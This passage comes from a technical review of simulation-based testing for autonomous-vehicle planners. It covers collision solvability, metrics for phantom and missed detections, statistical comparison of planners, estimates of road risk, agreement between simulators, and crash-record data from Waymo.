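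Another approach is to generate the collisions and then discard the unavoidable ones. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, separated avoidable from unavoidable collisions at simulated junctions with several road users. STRIVE, a method introduced by Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, keeps the other vehicles' movements close to those that caused the crash and searches for a plausible path on which the ego vehicle hits nothing. If it finds none, it discards the scene. It found such a path for 87% of the collisions involving a rule-based planner and 82% of those involving a replayed human drive. Rempe and colleagues give a car squeezed by several others as an example of a collision from which nothing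 can be learned about the planner.

STRIVE's search can err by missing a safe path or, like OnCue's manoeuvre search, by finding one that depends on knowing what the other cars will do next.

Ruan and colleagues calculate solvability from physical limits instead. For two vehicles approaching head-on, they start with the distance both would need to stop if they reacted instantly and braked as hard as possible:

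v₁² / (2b₁) + v₂² / (2b₂)

Here v is each vehicle's speed and b its maximum braking rate. If both vehicles travel at 15 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the distance is about 28 metres. If the gap is smaller, the software checks whether the vehicles could still move far enough sideways in the time left. But this score covers only the ego vehicle and one adversary at a time. If swerving left avoids one adversary but hits another, each encounter may look solvable even though no manoeuvre avoids both.

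### Counting only the collisions a good driver would avoid

It is harsh to fault a planner for missing a safe path that only a driver with perfect foresight could find. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the planner with a careful and competent driver. Its method, CARS, replays each collision with the adversary's movements unchanged but has a model of such a driver control the ego vehicle's speed. After a reaction delay, the model brakes gently if the ego vehicle would be unable to stop in time were the adversary to brake hard, and more firmly if a collision is imminent. CARS attributes the collision to the planner only if the model driver avoids it.

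On nuScenes scenes, the reference driver avoided 88.7% of the collisions that CARS generated, compared with 44.8% for SafeSim, 21.1% for Bezier-CAT and 7.3% for STRIVE. The result depends on the driver model. With two alternative models, CARS's share was 79.7% and 97.1%, and all three models avoided the collision in 73.8% of cases.

STRIVE's 7.3% is far below the 82–87% of collisions for which its own search found a solution. The planners and scenes differed, but so did the standards. STRIVE's search can steer and use information about the future, while the reference driver stays on the ego vehicle's recorded path and can only brake. Head-on collisions were the most common type in Rempe and colleagues' tests, and braking alone does little when a car is coming towards the ego vehicle in its own lane. The limits of a braking-only model may also help explain why CARS's share fell to 57.5% at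 roundabouts.

Replaying the adversary's movements also makes the test easier for the reference driver. The adversary originally reacts to the planner and keeps closing in, but in the replay it heads for where the ego vehicle was in the original run. A reference driver who slows down may therefore escape an adversary that would otherwise have changed course to hit them.

CARS steers one adversary at a time, although it switched to a different one partway through in 12–16% of runs. Its results therefore do not show how quickly the share of avoidable collisions falls as more adversaries act at once. For each number of adversaries, a tester could measure that share by replaying all their movements with the reference driver in control.

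If the tester removes unsolvable tests separately at each level, the higher levels end up with a different and probably easier selection of base scenes. When the levels are nested and the added objects follow fixed movements, any manoeuvre that avoids all eight objects also avoids the first four, so a scene that is solvable with eight is solvable at every lower level. The tester can then keep only those scenes and compare the planner's results on the same set throughout. In the example with three escape routes, only about 50 of 1,000 base scenes would be left, so the tester would need a large supply of base scenes or a lower maximum number of adversaries.

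## Scoring missed hazards and needless braking

A planner that brakes for everything will rarely hit a hidden pedestrian and will never hit a phantom, so a tester who counts only the planner's own collisions could give it top scores in both kinds of test. On a real road, it would hardly move and would endanger the traffic behind it.

A milder version of this problem appeared in a closed-loop driving challenge in AlpaSim, a simulator from Nvidia. A scene scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded route. Otherwise the score depends on progress, and covering 80% of the recorded distance earns full marks. Being hit from behind only stops the progress count, so a vehicle rear-ended after that point still gets full marks.

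Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, raised their end-to-end planner's mean score from 0.517 to 0.599 by adding an emergency brake. In the first of two sets of runs on 150 scenes, at-fault collisions fell from 35 scenes to 12, but rear-end collisions rose from 15 to 25. The combined count therefore fell by about a quarter, from 50 to 37. The team acknowledges that the score rewards this trade-off and that such braking would be a severe hazard in real traffic.

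An early version of the brake was much worse. When the team replayed recorded runs, it braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but also in 29 of 46 runs where nothing was wrong. Most of these false alarms came from cars parked at the kerb, whose estimated outlines stuck out into the lane.

### Five measures from paired runs

A tester needs at least five measures to tell a careful planner from one that brakes too much. Each comes from a pair of runs with the same starting positions and random seeds, one with the perception error and one without.

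| Measure | How to compute it from the pair |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of pairs that crash only with the error, minus the share that crash only without it |
| Closest distance | Smallest gap to any real object without the error, minus the smallest gap with it |
| Hardest braking | Peak deceleration with the error, minus the peak without it |
| Rear-end conflicts | Rise in the braking that the car behind needs to avoid the ego vehicle, plus every rear-end collision |
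| Progress when no hazard exists | Distance covered with a phantom, divided by the distance without it |

The collision count includes every crash, whoever is at fault. In tests with hidden road users, progress is measured in the control run, without the hidden person.

Closest distance and rear-end conflicts matter because many dangerous runs end without a crash. In Ganiuly and colleagues' stop-and-go tests, missed detections brought the vehicle within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors. Phantom detections in their tests caused no collisions, but in 38.7% of the affected highway runs, the headway (the gap to the vehicle in front, measured in seconds of travel) fell below 1.2 seconds right after the needless braking.

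A simulation can miss rear-end conflicts because of how it models the driver behind. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) builds the pairs by copying the simulated world at a chosen instant and making the leading car brake in the copy, then records how close the follower comes. A pilot with the default Intelligent Driver Model as the follower produced no contacts, because that model keeps very large gaps. The study therefore varied the follower from timid to aggressive over 4,200 copies and reported the smallest gaps as well as contacts.

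A test should report the hardest braking as a number rather than as a pass or fail. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found that planners failed NAVSIM's comfort check in only 0.14% of evaluations, so the check hardly separates one planner from another. In nuPlan, they compared the planner Plan-R1 before and after training that rewarded a high score. The score rose, but so did the peak jerk, the fastest change in acceleration. With replayed traffic, the comfort check results showed no clear change.

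A test also needs enough harmless scenes to measure needless braking. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports two simulated campaigns. In one, a leading car braked, and the software missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. Just 18 trials in that campaign needed no braking, and the software braked in four of them, which is consistent with a true false-braking rate anywhere from about 6% to 48%. The other campaign, with crossing traffic, had 71,497 harmless trials. The software braked needlessly in 1.12% of them and missed 24% of the avoidable collisions.

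### One time to collision, three situations

Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It is the most common measure of urgency, but it has the same value for a real object and a phantom.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a stationary object appears in its list 30 metres ahead. The time to collision is 30 / 15 = 2 seconds. If the vehicle reacts at once, the braking it needs to stop in time is

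15² / (2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s²

If the object is real but missing from the list for the first second, the vehicle has only 15 metres left in which to stop and must brake at 15² / (2 × 15) = 7.5 m/s². A vehicle that can brake at only 6 m/s² would hit the object at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

A car now follows 20 metres behind, also at 15 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The table shows the two pairs of runs over ten seconds, assuming the phantom stays in the list and the ego vehicle can brake as hard as necessary.

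| | No object, correct list | Phantom | Real object, correct list | Real object, noticed 1 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision at the start | None | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Hardest braking | 0 | 3.75 m/s² | 3.75 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| Braking the car behind needs | 0 | 4.1 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² | 9.0 m/s² |
| Distance covered | 150 m | 30 m | 30 m | 30 m |

Each error adds 3.75 m/s² to the hardest braking, so the two errors can't be distinguished by that measure alone. The phantom reduces progress by 80% and makes the driver behind brake firmly when there is no need. The late detection doesn't reduce progress, but the driver behind then has to brake at 9 m/s², close to the limit of tyres on a dry road.

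### Measuring errors by the effort they demand

Kaul and colleagues' effort ratings capture this difference. Computing them requires only a detector's output and the true positions of objects, so a tester can use them on recorded drives without running a planner.

For a phantom at distance R with speed u, the braking demand on an ego vehicle with speed v and reaction time t is

a = (v − u)² / (2 × [R − (v − u) × t])

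False Speed Reduction is the average of this demand multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. It estimates how much speed the vehicle would lose by braking needlessly. Maximum Deceleration Rate applies to missed detections and is the highest demand at any moment while the object goes undetected, capped at 10 m/s². The formula for a is the same for a real object that keeps a constant speed, but finding the demand requires a numerical solution if the object is accelerating or braking.

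With the team's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car in the example would have to brake at 4.4 m/s² for the phantom at 30 metres and at 6.3 m/s² half a second later. If the phantom lasts for those two frames, one second in total, the False Speed Reduction is about 5.3 m/s, which is in the team's most serious category, starting at 5 m/s. A real object still missing from the list at 15 metres would require braking at 10.7 m/s², so its Maximum Deceleration Rate is the highest possible score, 10.

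A third measure, Lateral Evasion Acceleration, covers steering. If the vehicle must move y metres sideways in T seconds, it needs a sideways acceleration of 2y / T². In one recorded scene, a detector missed the car ahead for 38 frames and the braking demand reached the cap. If the next lane was free, a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough.

The team applied the measures to three detectors. These are the totals for cars in nuScenes, with each object counted once however long the error lasted:

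| Detector | Phantoms | Total False Speed Reduction | Missed objects | Total Maximum Deceleration Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s | 3,252 | 7,550 m/s² |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s | 3,554 | 8,247 m/s² |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s | 3,865 | 9,766 m/s² |

CenterPoint reported more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but its phantoms would have caused a third less slowing. BEVFusion had by far the least needless braking but the highest total for missed objects, a trade-off that a single score would hide. The order of CenterPoint and AB3DMOT reversed on another dataset, Argoverse 2, where AB3DMOT had less than half of CenterPoint's False Speed Reduction.

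The totals for missed objects are probably far too high. The filter for objects that could hit the ego vehicle ignores lanes, and it let through 98% of missed objects. In nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical braking demand were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Testers who use these measures to choose errors for simulation should first remove objects that are not on the planned route or heading for it.

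A closed-loop test can directly measure how much speed a vehicle loses when it brakes for a phantom. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) scores collision mitigation and false activations separately, using the vehicle's speed when the brake triggers, its speed at any impact and its lowest speed afterwards.

### Measuring errors by their effect on the plan

The effort measures use a simple formula for braking, while an older approach puts the error through an actual planner. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network to predict where a human driver would go over the next few seconds. It gives a probability for every small square of road at each future moment. They ran it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and added up the differences between the two forecasts:

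PKL = sum over future moments and squares of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability given the true objects, and q is the probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector has a planning KL-divergence (PKL) of zero. When PKL and standard detection scores differed on which scene had the worse errors, people chose the same scene as PKL 79% of the time.

PKL's weakness is that it measures how much the plan changes without accounting for how much harm the change does. Suppose a phantom reduces the probability of driving on from 90% to 10%. If the only options are driving on and stopping, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If a missed pedestrian raises that probability from 10% to 90%, the divergence is also 1.76, although the first error causes a needless stop and the second may kill someone.

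*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* examines how perception errors affect the way a planner compares its options. Many planners give each option a value and choose the one with the highest value. The method therefore splits a perception error into a planning-critical part, which changes the difference in value between two options, and a planning-invariant part, which does not.

In the paper's example, a traffic cone stands at the left edge of the road, but perception places it in the vehicle's path. Driving on is worth 0 if the path is clear and −10 if the vehicle hits the cone, while a hard stop is always worth −5. Driving on is therefore better by 5 given the cone's true position, but stopping appears better by 5 given the perceived one, so the error shifts the preference by 10. If perception had moved the cone to the right edge instead, the error would have been entirely planning-invariant.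 The full method compares every option the planner considered with the one that was truly best, and reports the largest shift in preference.

This method can detect errors that PKL barely penalises. In one recorded scene, a phantom produced braking with a jerk of −76.4 m/s³, compared with −0.72 m/s³ for the plan based on the true objects, yet PKL rated the change as mild. The method also accounts for what the vehicle could have done. For a vehicle at 14 m/s that avoids hard braking, it rated a missed obstacle at 30 metres as worse than one at 20 metres, because the vehicle would have hit the nearer one anyway. When ten drivers compared pairs of scenes on which the two measures disagreed, they agreed with this method over PKL 61% of the time.

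Even so, the shift in preference does not separate phantoms from missed hazards. If the penalty for a collision in the cone example is 100 instead of 10, a phantom cone and a missed cone both shift the preference by 100. But the phantom adds a penalty of 5 for a needless stop, while the missed cone adds 95, because the vehicle incurs 100 for the collision instead of 5 for stopping. To measure this difference, the tester has to score the chosen action against the true scene. Cong and Luong do so with a loss that penalises both braking too little and braking without need. Among nuScenes frames where higher image resolution changed both this loss and a standard measure of detection quality, the two moved in opposite directions in 25–51% of cases, depending on the measure.

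All these results depend on the planner. Cong and Luong found that the same change in detections could help one planner and harm another, so scores from different planners are not comparable.

### Probing a planner with hypothetical objects

A tester can also find out where an error would matter before there is one. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, add a hypothetical object to the planner's list at one position after another and check whether the action changes. The positions where it does form the decision-sensitivity field:

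field = all positions x where action(list + object at x) ≠ action(list)

Their main planner is a braking controller with three actions. It keeps its speed if the most demanding object in its path requires less than 1 m/s² of braking, decelerates if the object requires between 1 and 3.5 m/s², and brakes hard if it requires 3.5 m/s² or more. At 15 m/s, stopping for a stationary object about 32 metres away requires 3.5 m/s². A vehicle that is already decelerating would brake hard for a new stationary object within that distance, and keep decelerating as before if the object was further away. Once it is braking hard, the field is empty because no new object can trigger a stronger action.

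The method also identifies the support, a set of detections that is enough to justify the current action. If two stopped cars each require hard braking, the action changes only if both are deleted, so removing objects one at a time would miss their effect.

The team built the method to save computing time. It runs a detector on a small version of the image, then re-examines at higher resolution only the regions that contain the field and the support. A tester can use the field to decide where to put phantoms and the support to decide which detections to delete.

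In closed-loop CARLA tests on 155 routes with three seeds each, the method caused 3.07 unnecessary hard-braking events per run, compared with 3.97 when the detector processed the whole image at the higher resolution. It also failed to brake when needed slightly less often, 0.28 times per run compared with 0.33. Avoidable collisions occurred in about two of the 465 runs (0.4%) with the method and about five (1.1%) with whole-image processing. Only the difference in needless braking was statistically clear, so the collision rate alone would have left the comparison undecided.

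A probe covers a single moment and, usually, a single added object. For two types of planner, the team proves that objects that don't change the action individually can't change it together. One type bases its action on the most demanding object, and the other picks from a fixed set of paths, rating each by its worst object. A planner that adds up a small penalty for every object could ignore two phantoms separately but react to them together. The probe also does not test whether a phantom would last long enough to pass the vehicle's filter.

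### Comparing two planners on the same tests

Two planners that face the same tests tend to fail on the same difficult ones, and a paired comparison removes the effect of this shared difficulty. Suppose planner A crashes in 20 of 200 tests and planner B in 10. If the tester treats the results as independent samples, the difference is 5 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 10.1, so the difference could be due to chance.

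Now suppose eight of the crashes happened in the same tests. A alone crashed in 12 tests and B alone in two. The tester gives each test a difference d, which is 1 if only A crashed, −1 if only B did and 0 otherwise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for language-model tests that applies equally well here, gives the standard error as

√(variance of d / number of tests)

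This is 1.8 points, and the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 8.6 points.

That interval is still too narrow if the 200 tests come from only 20 recorded drives. Ten scenes from one drive share a street, the weather and often the same traffic. In Miller's formula for grouped tests, the tester adds up each drive's deviations from the average difference before squaring them:

standard error = (1 / number of tests) × √(sum over drives of [sum of (d − average d) within the drive]²)

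If differences from the same drive have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows by about two-thirds, and the interval again includes zero. In one of Miller's language-model examples, ignoring the groups understated the standard error by a factor of three.

The tester can also get an interval with the bootstrap. They draw whole drives at random, with repeats allowed, recalculate the average difference, and do this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Cong and Luong resample whole scenes or recordings, never single frames. All intervals become unreliable with few groups, and *Position* (2025), another paper on language-model tests, warns against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

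A test can cover many frames and still provide little evidence if collisions are rare. *MOVER* (2026) compares driving models on 15,357 combinations of scene and forecast time, but the models had only 18 to 31 collisions each. The difference between 18 and 29 collisions could easily be chance (p = 0.14) even if the collisions were independent, which they were not.

Hiratsuka and colleagues found that their emergency brake raised the score by 0.082, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.143. The score rose in 41 scenes and fell in 28, a split that could be chance (p = 0.15). The two results are compatible because the count ignores the size of each change, and the gains were larger than the losses. But the team had tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so the true gain may be smaller.

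If the planners are equally good, five independent tests, one per measure, also have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 0.05 level. Zhu and colleagues address this with the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

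Crashed and unfinished runs have to stay in the denominator. Suppose planner A crashes in the 30 hardest of 100 tests and planner B completes them all. Peak braking averages 3 m/s² for both planners in the 70 easier tests, and 6 m/s² for B in the 30 hardest. If the tester drops the crashed runs, A averages 3 m/s² and B averages 3.9 m/s², so the safer planner appears to brake harder.

*MIRA-PRM* (2026), a study of path planning for inspection robots, avoids this by comparing path quality only on tasks that both methods complete and also reporting a time score that penalises every failure. In a driving test, a crashed run can be given a closest distance of zero and credited with the progress it made before impact.

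Testers should report software failures separately from driving errors, as *MOVER* does. If the simulator runs out of memory, the tester can repeat the test for both planners. If the planner stops responding, the run should count as a failure, because the same thing could happen on the road.

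## What a simulated failure rate says about the road

In OnCue's Anticipatory tests, the basic Intelligent Driver Model hit every pedestrian who came out from behind an obstruction. The tests include only pedestrians who step out when the car is too close to stop. Few pedestrians on a real street do this, so a car with that planner would not hit every pedestrian there. A benchmark score measures how often a planner fails in a chosen set of tests, while a crash rate also depends on how often the tested situations arise.

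A tester can write the road risk from perception errors as a sum over situations:

collisions per mile = sum over situations of (encounters per mile × chance of the error in that situation × chance of a collision given both)

Injection tests estimate only the last factor, because the tester introduces the error. The first factor has to come from records of ordinary driving, and the second from the real detector's output in that situation. A hidden road user involves no perception error, so the second factor does not apply, and the first is the rate at which people emerge from hidden places in front of the vehicle.

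Suppose a vehicle comes up behind a stopped car once every 1,000 miles. Its detector misses the stopped car for a dangerous length of time in one encounter in 1,000, and 5% of simulated runs with that error end in a collision. The rate is

1/1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per mile

or 5 collisions in 100 million miles.

If the 5% comes from 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 4.6 to 5.4 collisions per 100 million miles. A million runs would narrow that to 4.96 to 5.04. But if the detector actually misses one stopped car in 100, the true rate is 50, and you couldn't detect the error from either set of runs.

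Using one average for each factor can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half the encounters happen in daylight, with an error chance of 0.0001 and a collision chance of 2%, and half at night, with 0.0019 and 8%. The averages are still 0.001 and 5%, but the rate is now 7.7 collisions in 100 million miles, because most of the errors happen at night, when they are more likely to cause a collision.

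### When a planner passes every test

A planner that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

A planner that passed all 644 of Ma and colleagues' closed-loop tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/644, or 0.5%, on such tests. If all 644 had been runs of the stopped-car example, the upper limit on the collision rate would be about 0.5 collisions per 100 million miles, provided the other two factors were right.

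The bound holds only if the runs are independent. If a simulator repeats itself exactly, 644 replays of one scene count as a single run. Tests from the same recorded drive also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. The bound applies only to situations like those tested, in the same proportions.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road miles. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

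Measuring a rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 events. For deaths at the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles of driving. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) gives figures of this size as a reason developers turned to simulation.

The risk formula shows how many road miles simulation can save. In the stopped-car example, a fleet would have to drive about 1.9 billion miles to have 96 collisions, but only 96 million to have 96 dangerous misses. The fleet can drive a twentieth of the miles because simulation estimates the 1-in-20 chance that a miss leads to a collision. The detector still has to encounter 96,000 stopped cars to produce those misses, although a developer can run a new detector on recordings of earlier encounters.

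A December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the miles driven as all that is known about the vehicle. It argues that nobody would build one without precautions that give some confidence in advance, and proposes calculating how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a vehicle's rate of fatal crashes is 0.5 per 100 million miles, and allow a 10% chance that it is 5. By Bayes' theorem, 50 million miles without a fatal crash would raise their confidence in the lower rate from 90% to almost 99%. The zero-failure bound for the same miles would still be 6 per 100 million.

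The improvement depends on the starting figures. Simulation can help justify them, but an incorrect error probability in the simulation would carry over into the result. The calculation also assumes that the miles already driven remain relevant, which is doubtful after a major software update.

### Recovering a natural rate from hard tests

Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate that estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 1% would take about 10 billion random runs. They used importance sampling to make missed detections more common in the tests, and it can also make dangerous situations more common. Each result is again weighted by the situation's natural frequency divided by its frequency in the tests.

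Suppose a tester simulates pedestrians emerging from behind vans and gets these results:

| Reaction window | Share of real encounters | Test runs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one second | 1% | 500 | 200 |
| One second or more | 99% | 500 | 1 |

The planner crashed in 20% of the tests. With weights of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for the short windows and 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for the long ones, the natural crash rate is

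(200 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 1,000 ≈ 0.6%

The single crash with a long window makes up a third of this estimate, so the tester should run more tests of that kind, even though nearly all of them will end safely.

The method works only if the natural frequencies are known. If short windows really make up 5% of encounters instead of 1%, the crash rate is 2.2%. The tests must also include every kind of situation that can cause a crash, because reweighting cannot correct for cyclists who never appear in the tests.

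For hidden road users, the natural frequencies are hard to find. Even if the recordings that Ma and colleagues used were a fair sample of driving, their three usable conflicts are consistent with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 conflicts in that much driving. For adversaries, the tester would need a traffic model that gives a realistic probability for each of their movements.

### Do other simulators give the same result?

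The last factor, the chance of a collision, can also be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate. One check is to run the same tests in two simulators. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) did this with 592 scenarios and two open-source driving systems. Autoware Mini had to brake for a crossing pedestrian or respond to a car cutting in, while FrenetiX had to change lanes on a highway. Each scenario ran once in a detailed simulator (CARLA or BeamNG.tech) and once in a simple one that modelled vehicle motion more crudely. For Autoware Mini, the simple simulator also replaced lidar-based detection with the objects' true positions.

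The simulators agreed on whether the system passed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most scenarios were passes in both simulators, so high agreement would be expected by chance alone. The paper's detailed figures imply that two simulators with the same failure rates but unrelated results would have agreed on about 78% and 67%.

Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. The simple simulator reproduced 11% of the detailed simulator's failures for one system and 25% for the other. Fewer than 10% of the simple simulator's failures also occurred in the detailed one. The paper describes missed failures as the more common kind of disagreement, but these figures imply that false alarms were more common.

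The disagreement would probably be smaller in ordinary driving. Some of the scenarios came from a search for failures, which tends to produce borderline cases. Many failures also involved no crash. For example, FrenetiX failed if it came within half a metre of another vehicle or stopped more than two metres short of its goal, so a small difference in motion could change the result.

The team then built a tool that uses the simple simulator only when it predicts that the two simulators will agree. When the team reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the lane-change tests failed in the detailed one. A low failure rate in a simple simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety, even for scenarios chosen because the simulators should agree. Both driving systems also run on real research cars, but the team treated the detailed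 simulator's results as the correct ones.

An earlier study, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), tested three networks that steer along winding roads using camera images. When the search for failures used one simulator, 47% of the failures selected for checking recurred in all five reruns in each of two others. When the search used two simulators at once, 70% of the failures also occurred in the third. This was an easier check, though, because the tests had already failed in two simulators and had to fail in only one more.

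### Repeated runs that disagree

Some simulators give different results when the same test is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that vehicle movements in CARLA varied significantly between runs with the same starting conditions. Game engines perform many calculations in parallel, and the order in which they finish can change from run to run.

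Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2026), in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often a test result changes between runs when nothing in the test has changed. They repeatedly ran the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios in CARLA with TransFuser++, an end-to-end planner, and the result changed in 43.6% of the scenarios. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected.

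In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave inconsistent results. Differences in the test setup may explain part of the gap, because the MetaDrive planner was a small network that read simulated laser distances, and the MetaDrive scenarios had no pedestrians.

Random variation has little effect on an average over many scenes, but it can mislead a tester who compares individual runs. If the ego vehicle crashes in the run with a phantom but not in the run without one, the phantom may not be the cause. The tester should repeat both runs several times and compare how often each one crashes. Comparing the phantom-free runs with one another shows how much of the difference could be due to chance.

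### Replaying simulated tests on a track

Simulators can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can share the same simplifications. Replaying the tests with a real car would be a more direct check, but there is little evidence of this kind. Luo and colleagues ran only five track trials for each version of their planner, and Shen and colleagues compared a real obstacle with its virtual copy. Neither experiment replayed a large set of simulated failures on a track to count how many recurred.

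Such a study would have to replay simulated passes as well as failures, because replaying only the failures would reveal false alarms but not the dangers the simulator missed. Even 20 replayed passes without a collision would be consistent with a collision chance of up to 14%, so a track test of practical size can detect only large disagreements between the simulator and the track.

For phantoms, a tester could take a real car on an empty track, insert a false object into its object list, and compare its braking with the simulation. There would be no traffic behind to hit the car, and the test would include the real delays, brakes and tyres. The test would not show how often the detector produces such a phantom.

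### Realistic images and unknown errors

Yan and colleagues adopt Innes and Ramamoorthy's argument that simulations don't need realistic images. The argument is convincing for the last factor in the risk formula, because a planner that reads an object list responds to the same phantom in the same way, whatever the camera image looked like. Leaving out the images also saves money, since Innes and Ramamoorthy estimate that rendering and processing them makes a simulation about ten times as expensive.

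A perception error model can produce only the kinds of errors its builders included, so any other kind adds nothing to the simulated risk. Innes and Ramamoorthy's model, for example, leaves out phantoms. Yan and colleagues assume that error rates are known in advance, but acknowledge that the rates may change with weather, traffic and lighting. Their model also leaves out errors that always push a measurement in the same direction.

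Realistic images solve only part of this problem. They let the tester run the real perception software, which may make mistakes nobody had anticipated. But the renderer draws only the reflections, dirt and weather that its developers included, and its flaws can cause mistakes that a real camera image would not. Tests with these images also do not measure how often an error occurs on real roads.

A better way to look for errors missing from the model is to run the detector on new road recordings and count the errors that are practically impossible under the model. If there are none in 10,000 encounters with stopped cars, such errors could still occur in up to 3 encounters in 10,000, according to the zero-failure bound. In the worked example, the modelled error occurs in 10 encounters in 10,000, so the missing errors could add almost a third to the collision rate, or more if they are more dangerous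 than the modelled one.

Realistic images are therefore useful for discovering errors, but testers don't need them to measure how a planner responds to a known error. In both cases, testers need data from real driving to estimate how often the error occurs.

### What crash records add and lack

Crash records reflect unknown errors, natural traffic and real drivers behind the vehicle. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using data from about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The study was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers.

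Companies had to report even minor contact, whereas around half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the reports on automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo cars in driverless operation were involved in 64 of those 159.

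| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
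| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

The two rows on rear-end crashes count only those between two vehicles.

The overall rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, a difference far too large to be chance. But the data are sparse for the crashes most relevant to phantoms and hidden road users. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often, which suggests that needless braking was not causing many reportable crashes. However, the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes zero difference, and the study does not establish how many of the 13 crashes followed needless braking. The crash reports often lack detail, and companies had redacted part of nearly all of them.

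The absence of fatal crashes is also weak evidence. Human drivers would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time.

Crash records can show that a simulated rate is far too high. Suppose a simulation of these cars predicted that phantoms alone would cause one reportable rear-end crash per million miles. The cars should then have had about 50 such crashes, but they were hit from behind only 13 times for any reason. At a rate like the worked example's 5 per 100 million miles, phantoms would have caused only two or three crashes, which could easily go unnoticed among the 64.

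The comparison with human drivers is also imperfect. It excludes freeways for both groups, but the human data cover whole urban areas, which are larger than Waymo's service areas. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Much of that gap comes from the human rate, which was almost twice as high in Phoenix as in San Francisco. The damage threshold for reporting a crash is also lower in Phoenix. An average from these cities may not apply to a city with different traffic or weather.

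The records end in December 2024, so they may not reflect the software Waymo uses now. They are also of little use for judging other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey considers the current data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

Crash records also leave out missed detections and phantoms that did no harm, so a developer cannot use them to estimate the risk formula's chance of a detection error. The developer has to compare the detector's output with what was on the road, including on drives without a crash.

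## What standards and regulators accept from simulation

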